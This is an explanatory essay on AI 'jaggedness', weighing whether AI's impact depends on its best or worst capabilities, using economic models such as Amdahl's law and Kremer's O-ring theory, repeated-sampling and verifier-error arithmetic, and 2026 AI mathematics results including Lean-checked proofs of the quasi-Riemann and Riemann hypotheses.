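# Whether AI's transformative impact depends on its best capabilities or its weakest ones

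## The question and what each side claims

Jaggedness is an AI system's uneven profile of strengths and weaknesses compared with people. The leading systems of late 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but still fail at parts of ordinary office jobs. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether the strengths or the weaknesses will decide how much AI changes the world. Some think its economic and scientific importance depends on what it does best. Others think the tasks it does badly will hold back automation and growth, however good it gets at everything else.

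On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities concluded in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) relays a report that the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with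 the model.

The research group Epoch AI has been giving AI models parts of its staff's work. One task, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), was to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to follow. Claude Fable 5.1 included so much information that its graph didn't communicate anything, while an Epoch designer given the same brief made a clean, simple chart. Yet the same model usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly handed that step over to it. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks in November, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees.

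### Where the word comes from

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, described an experiment in which GPT-4 helped management consultants with most tasks but hurt their work on another. The working paper, from September 2023, gave the discussion the image of a jagged frontier. Among tasks that people find equally difficult, some fall inside the frontier, where AI improves the work, and others fall outside it, where AI makes the work worse. Professionals get no obvious signal of which side a task is on, as Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) stresses in looking back on the study.

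Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" on July 25, 2024, in a post about models that solve complex math problems but give the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a word history on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, shows that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, pointed out the earlier phrase in a reply three minutes later. Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it. The two phrases differ slightly, because the consultants' frontier separates work that people do better with AI from work that they do worse with it, whereas Karpathy was writing about the models alone.

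Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define the idea more exactly. They express a model's score on each task as a distance above or below the human average, in standard deviations of human performance, and measure jaggedness by the spread of those distances. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, scored about two standard deviations above the average human expert at competition math and about one below the average person at visual puzzles. A model would count as perfectly smooth if it beat people by the same margin at every task, or if it lost to them by the same margin at every task.

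Jaggedness alone therefore doesn't limit AI's impact, since a very jagged system could still outdo people at every task. The dispute is about the capabilities that fall below human level and how much they reduce that impact.

### Judging by peaks and judging by failures

People disagree partly because they look at different parts of AI's performance, even before they consider its economic effects. Coey (2026) observed in *On Jaggedness* that every model so far has made basic mistakes at something, so people who judge AI by its worst performance see slow progress. Others can judge the same models by their best performance and see fast progress, because that performance keeps improving.

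Whether people judge AI by its best or worst capabilities need not determine whether they are optimistic about its impact. A pessimist could accept AI's best work and still argue that it will change little. Coey thinks few people take this position in practice, and that those who focus on AI's best work tend to be optimistic about its capabilities, while those who focus on its failures tend to be pessimistic.

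Coey also warns against judging AI by its failures out of caution. If an AI's abilities are very uneven, its average and best performance will be far beyond human level by the time its worst reaches it, so anyone who waits for the last failure to disappear will recognize AI's impact late. That seems right for someone preparing for AI's effects on a country. It is less useful to a manager deciding whether to let a system handle the accounts unsupervised, because the manager needs to know about its failures.

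Coey adds that the gap between best and worst is growing. The example from Morris and colleagues suggests the opposite, since their index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But that example has only two tasks, and the math test has only 15 questions. The older model already averaged about 13 right answers, so its stronger task had almost no room to improve. Any test with a maximum score will make a model's abilities look more even as models improve, whether or not the real gap is shrinking.

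### Tasks, jobs and substitution

A task is a unit of work that can be given to a person or a machine, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation means that a machine takes over a task, but not necessarily the whole job. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) quotes the economist Alex Imas, who expects machines to take over some of the tasks in a typical job and leave the others, perhaps freeing the worker for bigger things. Metz cites the pocket calculator as a precedent, since decades ago it could do arithmetic faster than any person but could not replace an accountant.

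How much the leftover tasks matter depends on how they relate to the rest. Two tasks are complementary when both are needed and more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. A hospital that can read scans instantly and almost for free still needs someone to nurse the patients, however many scans it reads.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one task's output can replace another's. When it is high, a firm that gets one kind of work very cheaply can use more of that work and less of other kinds. When it is below 1, every task is essential. Making one task cheaper then raises total output for a while, but once the scarce task becomes the limit, further price cuts add almost nothing. The elasticity is a property of the work, not of the AI. Two economists can therefore agree on what a model can and cannot do and still give very different forecasts,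 because they disagree about how easily other work can replace the tasks it cannot do.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about jaggedness usually contain some mixture of these:

1. AI's strongest capabilities set how large its effects can be.
2. AI's weakest capabilities set how much work can run without people.
3. AI's strengths today predict that its weaknesses will soon go.

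A person can believe the first two and doubt the last. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, comes close to doing so. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she argued that AI may keep getting better and also keep failing in important ways, and that this is compatible with severe disruption in the short run and with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things.

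**The strongest capabilities set the size of the effects.** Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, wrote in *The Overhang* in September that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy, provided people guide and harness them properly. On this view, human guidance makes up for the models' weaknesses, and their strongest capabilities determine how much there is to gain.

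The research firm SemiAnalysis has built a benchmark, GDPx, on a related idea. It leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on chip design, cybersecurity, biology and eight other fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that AI's impact is very unevenly spread and that they expect it to become more so. They add that a top model is already not worth its price for many tasks. On this view, anyone tracking frontier models should watch the fields where the models will matter most.

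Strictly read, this claim is only about AI's best capabilities, so a few years of disappointing growth would not refute it. It would be refuted if those capabilities kept improving in biology or chip design but the fields' output did not change over a long period. Evidence that guiding the models takes about as much work as it saves would also refute it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists indicators to watch, including patents per dollar of research spending and the success rate of clinical trials. It reported no upturn in scientific productivity as of May 2026, but so far this is weak evidence against the claim because such effects take years to appear in the statistics.

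**AI's weakest capabilities determine how much work it can do without people.** Hong and colleagues hold a practical version of this view. The best models they tested met about two-thirds of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so a person had to find and fix the mistakes. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Metz also interviewed, says that problems can come from anywhere and that people do not always know where the gaps are, which makes this supervision hard to reduce. If failures occurred only in known places, a person could check just those.

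Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, applies this idea to the whole economy. According to AI Frontiers, he calls a task easy when it has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome, as computing a tax return does. Diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers is hard. As AI takes over the easy tasks, he expects workers to move to the hard ones, where AI contributes little. He therefore projects that productivity will rise only slightly, by 0.71% over ten years.

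Evidence for the other side would be work that runs with no staff even though AI still fails at tasks in the old job description. Coey thinks firms will find ways to arrange this. They can build new sequences of tasks that include only what AI does reliably, so that its other weaknesses don't matter. This is a fair correction, because the relevant weakness is the worst one among the capabilities that the work needs, and people can sometimes redesign the work.

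**One view is that AI's strengths are a sign that its weaknesses will soon disappear.** Toner's clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends a straight line to an automated AI researcher. Placing AI systems on a single scale like this makes sense only if their abilities improve more or less together. Toner finds the same assumption behind talk of "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could do everything a human remote worker does, and behind the expectation that AI will automate AI research and then fix its own remaining faults.

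The economist Anton Korinek has a less schematic version. He treats task difficulty as a continuum, with AI able to do harder tasks as developers add computing power and data, and growth in his scenarios reaches 18% a year. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold gap between his figure and Acemoglu's, but it compares Korinek's yearly rate with Acemoglu's total for a decade, so the real gap is much larger. The gap exists mainly because Acemoglu expects the hard tasks to stay hard for the period that matters and Korinek does not. Almost none of it comes from different opinions of current models.

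The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* states the main objection, which is that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. The essay quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever on the same problem: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." If that is right, we would learn rather little from a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis about when a model will lay out a good graphic.

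There is evidence that the valleys are filling in. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have gone, and Imas says that "the valleys in the technology are closing." Neither observation quite establishes the claim, because companies find and fix shortcomings, and a weakness that engineers worked to remove did not disappear merely because the model was good at something else. Failures that disappeared without anyone working on them would be better evidence. It would count against the claim if each repaired failure were replaced by another that was just as expensive. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes something in between, where simple errors are no longer the issue, but the model's first attempt at a literature course was accurate and joyless, and the model did not detect this.

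### What "transformative" means

People also mean different things when they call AI transformative, and the answer to the question can change with the meaning.

In the least demanding sense, transformative impact means a major scientific result. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would qualify, whatever the model's weaknesses in other areas. A tenfold rise in a field's rate of progress is much more demanding, because the field would have to sustain a decade's advance every year, with experiments, checking and every other part of research moving fast enough not to hold up the rest.

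Economists usually use "transformative impact" to mean faster growth of gross domestic product (GDP). The forecasts that AI Frontiers collected for AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, and the highest and lowest differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. One reason for the low forecasts is an effect that the economist William Baumol described. Sectors that resist productivity gains, such as health care and education, take a growing share of spending as other sectors become more efficient, which lowers average productivity growth.

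Another possible impact is mass automation of jobs, which need not accompany faster growth. In Acemoglu's model, AI displaces workers from easy tasks while growth barely increases. Growth could also accelerate with most people still employed, if AI made them much more productive. Science can advance faster than either growth or automation. Coey imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what physicists knew in 1904 but would still be worse than the best human at selling business software.

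The word "transformative" leaves the timing open. The Yale Review essay describes a school of thought that expects AI to change society as deeply as writing or the printing press did, but gradually, and therefore calls it a "normal technology". Someone from that school and someone who expects mass unemployment by 2030 could both say "transformative" without agreeing on much. Mollick's terms also need careful reading. He thinks the September models were already enough for transformative impact, and he defines artificial general intelligence as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

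## When the best attempt decides the result and when the weakest step does

An AI's weak spots matter more in some processes than in others, depending on how the tasks combine. Economists describe this with the generalised mean, a family of averages that runs from the worst score to the best. If n tasks have scores x₁ to xₙ, their generalised mean is

M = [ (x₁^θ + x₂^θ + … + xₙ^θ) / n ]^(1/θ)

The exponent θ (theta) sets how much low scores count. At θ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of θ move the result toward the lowest score, and higher values move it toward the highest. At θ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as θ nears 0. This is the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product.

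Suppose a process has two tasks, and an AI scores 100 on one and 1 on the other.

| Kind of mean | θ | σ | Result | Result if the 100 doubles | Result if the 1 doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +∞ | negative | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | infinite | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

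Two people who agree on both scores can therefore put the result anywhere from 1 to 100. They can also disagree about which task to improve. With the geometric mean (θ = 0), doubling either score helps equally. Doubling the strong score helps more when θ is above 0, and doubling the weak score helps more when θ is below 0.

Unevenness can be an advantage. Scores of 100 and 1 have the same ordinary average as two scores of 50.5, but they give a lower result when θ is below 1 and a higher one when θ is above 1. So jaggedness lowers the result in most processes that economists study, but raises it when only the best score counts.

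The exponent θ and the elasticity of substitution σ are related by θ = (σ − 1)/σ, so any elasticity between 0 and 1, as in growth models with strong bottlenecks, gives a negative θ. Charles Jones used the formula in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2010) to study how problems with one input, such as electricity, can keep a country poor. He noted that growth models rarely emphasise the range near the maximum, where the elasticity turns negative. A model with a positive elasticity can't describe a process in which only the best attempt counts, so if it finds that bottlenecks dominate, that result may not apply to such a process.

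### Amdahl's law and its ceiling

Computer scientists know the harmonic case as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If part of a program takes up a fraction p of the running time, and engineers make that part k times as fast, the whole program runs 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times as fast. If the part takes half the time and becomes 100 times as fast, the program runs 1.98 times as fast, as in the table. Speeding up that part can never make the program more than twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If the part took 90% of the time, the limit would be ten times as fast.

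Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses this ceiling as a rough test of a field's θ. If two equally weighted inputs both start at 1 and one improves without limit, their geometric mean also grows without limit, but their harmonic mean never exceeds 2. So if an important research task has become vastly easier and the field's progress has not taken off, θ is probably well below zero. In another of his tests, θ is at most zero if failure at one critical task ruins the whole project.

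Amdahl's law assumes that the division of effort stays the same. A laboratory would usually change it, and Benjamin Jones's model lets it move money from tasks that machines have made cheap to tasks that remain slow. In the two-task example, reallocating effort optimally raises the harmonic result from 1.98 to 3.3 and the ceiling from 2 to 4. A bottleneck therefore limits progress less when people can shift resources to it, although a ceiling remains. It has its full effect when extra resources don't help, as with an experiment that takes a year regardless of funding.

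### When one mistake spoils the rest

A slow task delays the others, but a badly done task can destroy their value. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. His formula for a firm's expected output is

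E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is the firm's capital, α sets how much extra capital adds, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, if everyone performs perfectly. The important part is the product of the q's. Each q is the share of the product's maximum value that survives a task, on average. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or one who always takes 5% off its value. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent.

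Kremer also assumes that a firm can't make up for poor quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good one. This is why Charles Jones treats Kremer's theory as the extreme case of complementary inputs, where the scarcest input limits how many products a firm can make. But the qualities of the tasks multiply, so a 1% improvement in any task's quality raises output by 1%, whether that task was the best or the worst. The weak task matters more because quality cannot exceed 1. A task at 0.99 has almost no room to improve, while perfecting one at 0.2 would multiply output by five.

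Even a small error rate at each step can make a long job likely to fail. If a job has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole job about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). To complete it half the time, the AI would need to get each step right 99.3% of the time.

That calculation leaves out checking along the way. In one version of Kremer's model, workers detect mistakes between stages, which saves the later work. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where the master painted the face and hands only if an assistant's work on the rest of the figure was acceptable. If an AI can also repeat a failed step, with perfect detection and one independent second try at each step, the 100-step job succeeds 96% of the time. The 13% figure is for an AI that works through the whole chain without noticing or repairing anything, so it shouldn't be applied to every AI agent with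 a 2% error rate.

### Giving each step to whoever does it better

A jagged AI's low scores pull down the whole product only if the AI has to do every task. Coey extends Kremer's product by giving each task a score for the AI and a score for a person. A firm can pay to separate the tasks and give each to whichever scores higher. If separating them is cheap enough, output is the product of the higher scores.

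Suppose a job has ten steps. The AI scores 0.99 on nine of them and 0.2 on the tenth, and a person scores 0.9 on all ten.

| Who does the work | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.99⁹ × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Person alone | 0.9¹⁰ | 0.35 |
| Each step to the better of the two | 0.99⁹ × 0.9 | 0.82 |

The AI is better than the person at nine of the ten steps but worse at the job as a whole. If a person takes over the tenth step, the two together achieve more than twice what people could without AI. In this example, the weakest capability determines whether the AI can work alone, and the strongest ones account for nearly all of the gain from using it. Further progress on the nine good steps would add little, whether the AI works alone or with a person. Perfecting all nine would raise the AI's solo result to 0.2 and the shared result to 0.9.

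Coey's result depends on how much value is lost when the work is divided. Handing the job to the person and back again takes two transfers, and each could lose some information. In this example, the firm does better to divide the work than to leave everything to the person unless each transfer destroys more than about a third of the job's value. This margin is large, but it shrinks quickly when the AI's good and bad steps alternate, because the work changes hands more often.

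Coey also points out that some jobs are too messy to split into single tasks, so a firm can only assign bundles. Suppose the AI's weak step can't be separated from four of its good ones. The person then has to do all five, the AI does the other five, and the result falls from 0.82 to 0.56. If all ten steps form one bundle, the firm must again choose between 0.18 and 0.35. Bundling lowers the result less when the AI is about equally good at all the steps in each bundle.

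The firm must also know which step is weak. If it mistakenly gives the person a step the AI does well, the result is 0.17, slightly worse than the AI alone. This is a serious difficulty for the model because, as Joshua Gans remarks, people do not always know where the gaps are. Coey hopes AI systems will learn to send a task to a person exactly when the person would do it better.

### Strong links and weak links

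The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who writes the blog Experimental History, calls a problem weak-link when overall quality depends on the worst parts and strong-link when it depends on the best. Car engines are weak-link, since excellent spark plugs are no use with a broken transmission. Music is strong-link, because people listen to the songs they like and ignore the rest. Venture capital is also strong-link, because the returns from one billion-dollar company can cover the losses from many failed ones.

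The same activity can belong to either category, depending on what someone wants from it. A patient who needs a wart removed mainly wants to avoid a terrible doctor, and an average one will do. A patient with a terminal disease needs the best doctor available.

Mastroianni thinks science is a strong-link problem, meaning that its progress depends on the best work rather than the worst. Newton's recipe for the philosopher's stone did little lasting damage because later scientists dropped it and kept his laws of physics. If he's right, an AI that produced a thousand worthless theories and one great one would be very valuable to science.

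Readers objected that one bad study can do enormous harm, and their main example was Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent research linking vaccination to autism. A reply in the *Experimental History* comments distinguishes understanding the world, which is strong-link, from making sure everyone believes the right things, which is weak-link. Mastroianni would probably agree. In *The rise and fall of peer review*, he had already used the autism paper as evidence against trying to keep bad work out, because it passed review at a prestigious journal and gained credibility from that, and the journal took twelve years to retract it.

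The reply is fair, since researchers did find out that the paper was wrong and the harm came from what parents believed. But bad work can also slow discovery itself. Dan Elton, in *A Defense of Peer Review*, cites fraud in Alzheimer's research that diverted hundreds of millions of dollars and years of effort, and 3,200 papers that scientists wrote about cold fusion. Mastroianni answers the general worry in *The dance of the naked emperors* by saying that people quickly learn to ignore bad papers, as they do junk mail. In Elton's cases, experts took a long time to do so. Science seems to be strong-link over the long run, but less so while good and bad work are hard to tell apart.

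### A hundred attempts at 2%

An AI that solves a problem only 2% of the time can still be useful if it can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so it has about an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once. The same calculation gave the 100-step chain, with its 98% success rate per step, only a 13% chance of succeeding.

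The strong-link calculation holds when attempts require few resources, they do not all go wrong in the same way, someone can recognise a success, and failures do little harm.

The cost of an attempt is the easiest factor to judge. If 2% of attempts succeed, a success takes 50 attempts on average, which is affordable when each attempt is a computer program but not when each is a large clinical trial.

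Repeated attempts help less when they fail on the same problems. An AI with an average success rate of 2% might have a 2% chance on every problem, or it might always solve 2% of the problems and never solve the others, in which case 100 attempts are no better than one. Real models are somewhere in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that solves a math problem from a standard collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

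Using different models helps less than one might hope. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models and found that all of the models failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. No method of picking one model's answer to each problem could have scored above 94.8% on this set, since no model solved those 17.

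Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. One plausible reason is that accurate models make few careless errors, so most of their errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

A correct attempt is of little use if nobody can tell which one it is. On a test of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority often settled on a shared mistake.

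A checker can do better than a vote, but even a small error rate matters when right answers are rare. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and also accepts 1% of wrong ones. In 100 attempts at 2%, it will accept about two right answers and one wrong one. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the probability of ending up with a correct answer when someone picks at random from the accepted ones:

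S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, s is the probability that it is accepted, and N is the number of attempts. In the example a is 0.02 and s is 0.0298, so 100 attempts give a success rate of 64% instead of 87%. More attempts hardly help, because S can never exceed a/s, which is 67%, so even with unlimited attempts the answer would be wrong in one case out of three.

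The problem gets worse as the task gets harder. If the AI were right only once in 1,000 attempts, the same checker would cap success at 9%, since it would accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-driven discovery, reaches the same conclusion for a system that keeps searching a field. As valid new finds become rare, invalid ones can come to make up most of what the system accepts, even if its error rate is low. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly shows that, on a single problem, an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false pass. This is a problem for the strong-link view because the discoveries people most want from AI need the most attempts.

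Formal proof is the main exception. A proof checker does not accept wrong proofs, so the ceiling is 100%. It may reject or fail to process some right ones, but that only adds time. If it missed half of the right proofs in the 2% example, 200 attempts would be about as likely to succeed as 100 with a checker that missed none. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes between these two kinds of checking error. Software is a middle case. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, explains that programmers' tests examine only what a program does when it runs, and are less thorough than a proof checker.

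Asking several AI judges does not reliably catch wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one math test fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote raises the ceiling on accuracy only if it accepts fewer wrong answers for each right one.

**Harm from wrong answers.** Rejected attempts usually waste only computing time, but a wrong answer that passes the check can do damage. In the 2% example, about two in three accepted answers are right. If acting on a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the expected gain is negative and it is better not to try.

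Stroebl and colleagues tested this trade-off on programming problems with several models that are now old. They used a basic set of tests as the checker and a much larger set to find out which accepted programs were correct. They then gave 1 point for each correct program and subtracted between 0 and 8 points for each faulty one. When faulty programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. The AI tends to solve easy problems within the first few attempts. Later attempts are mostly on hard problems, where a program that passes the basic tests is more likely to be faulty.

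## Discoveries that need only one success

The best argument for judging AI by its strongest capabilities is that some work has to succeed only once. An accountant has to get the books right every month, but once a theorem is proved, the proof stays correct whatever else its author gets wrong. Everyone can also use it at the same time, because it is easy to copy. If a system proves an important theorem, predicts the structure of an important protein or writes a much faster algorithm, that result is just as useful even if the system is bad at graphic design.

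Coey applies the argument to scientific work whose results are easy to verify, where one correct proof or one material with the right properties answers the question. The argument is even stronger when people would not have found the result themselves, because the AI then does more than save them time.

Mathematics is the natural place to test this because a proof can settle a question. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI went from competition problems for teenagers to the most famous open problem in the field.

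### From competition problems to research problems

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. People had written the problems and knew the solutions. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language with only one submission each. Olympiad coordinators marked Google's proofs, and former medalists marked OpenAI's.

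Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the AI models' medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad showed little new. On a difficulty scale devised by the US team's coach, Evan Chen, the five problems they solved rated between 5 and 25, and the one they didn't solve rated 50. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30. No problem in the contest fell in the range that would have shown whether the models had improved, so the result could reflect anything from a small improvement to a fairly large one. Epoch did credit the models with better reliability, since they produced five proofs without a logical gap and with no second chance.

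The easiest problem for people gave the models some trouble. It concerns lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition, but they lost no marks for it. A proof counts however it is reached, so an AI can often work around a weakness that would slow it down in a job with a fixed procedure.

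Epoch's reading was sound, but the limit suggested by the sixth problem did not last long. Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark consists of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for it, with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

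That month GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem in Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. AI had by then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch declared the set saturated. No single model had to solve them all in one sitting, as an exam would require. But one success is enough for discovery, because a mathematician with one problem to solve can try every model and keep whichever answer works.

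It also matters little to that mathematician that the best model for math is not the best at everything. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, but 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The people who wrote FrontierMath's problems already knew the answers, so even an AI with a perfect score would have discovered nothing new. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer test from Epoch, made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose the problems, and an AI must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problem statements are in Lean, so a computer can check a solution that no person has seen before.

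### 372 open problems in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. (Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results.) *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs because one suitable object is enough.

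The people involved did little of the mathematics. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that time at $100 to $1,000.

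The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000, so the model got a publishable result on about 9% of them and a full solution on about 6%. A 6% success rate would be hopeless for bookkeeping, but it is extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is less than a few months of a researcher's salary.

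A search for proofs can fail thousands of times before it succeeds, but the proof it finds is valid only if every step is correct. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, and human readers have to check the rest. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. A mistake in one result can also affect others that depend on it. The release includes a 62-page solution to a famous question about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. That solution relies on two other new results in the release, so a gap in either would leave it incomplete.

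The most important result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, every zero in a certain strip lies on its center line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so by symmetry there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side.

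The result shows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, the limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. OpenAI says the proof did not come from the standard procedure, so it took a special effort. Its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses an existing definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely that the wrong thing was proved by accident.

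### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude had failed at the full hypothesis in the summer. On August 12, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress only on a related problem. Alpöge's timeline of the successful attempt covers about six weeks, from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result that he lists as the starting point, to November 16, though he and Claude had already worked together for months.

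Alpöge describes two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, in a note quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He came up with the plan to combine them and guided Claude to a setting in the real problem where the same tricks might work. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One of Claude's suggestions was to apply a transformation called the theta lift repeatedly, in a chain whose length grows with the size of the problem. Alpöge thought this line alone would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

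*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, says that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The proof is therefore good evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, but weaker evidence of what the AI can do alone. The theorem's value doesn't depend on how they divided the work.

A proof checker can confirm that every step follows, but people must first make sure that the computer's version of the theorem means what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before the proof existed. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. They ran the proof checkers on an exported copy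 so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 modules in the code. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, whereas mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years. The argument from best capabilities relies on this difference between the work of finding a result and the work of checking it.

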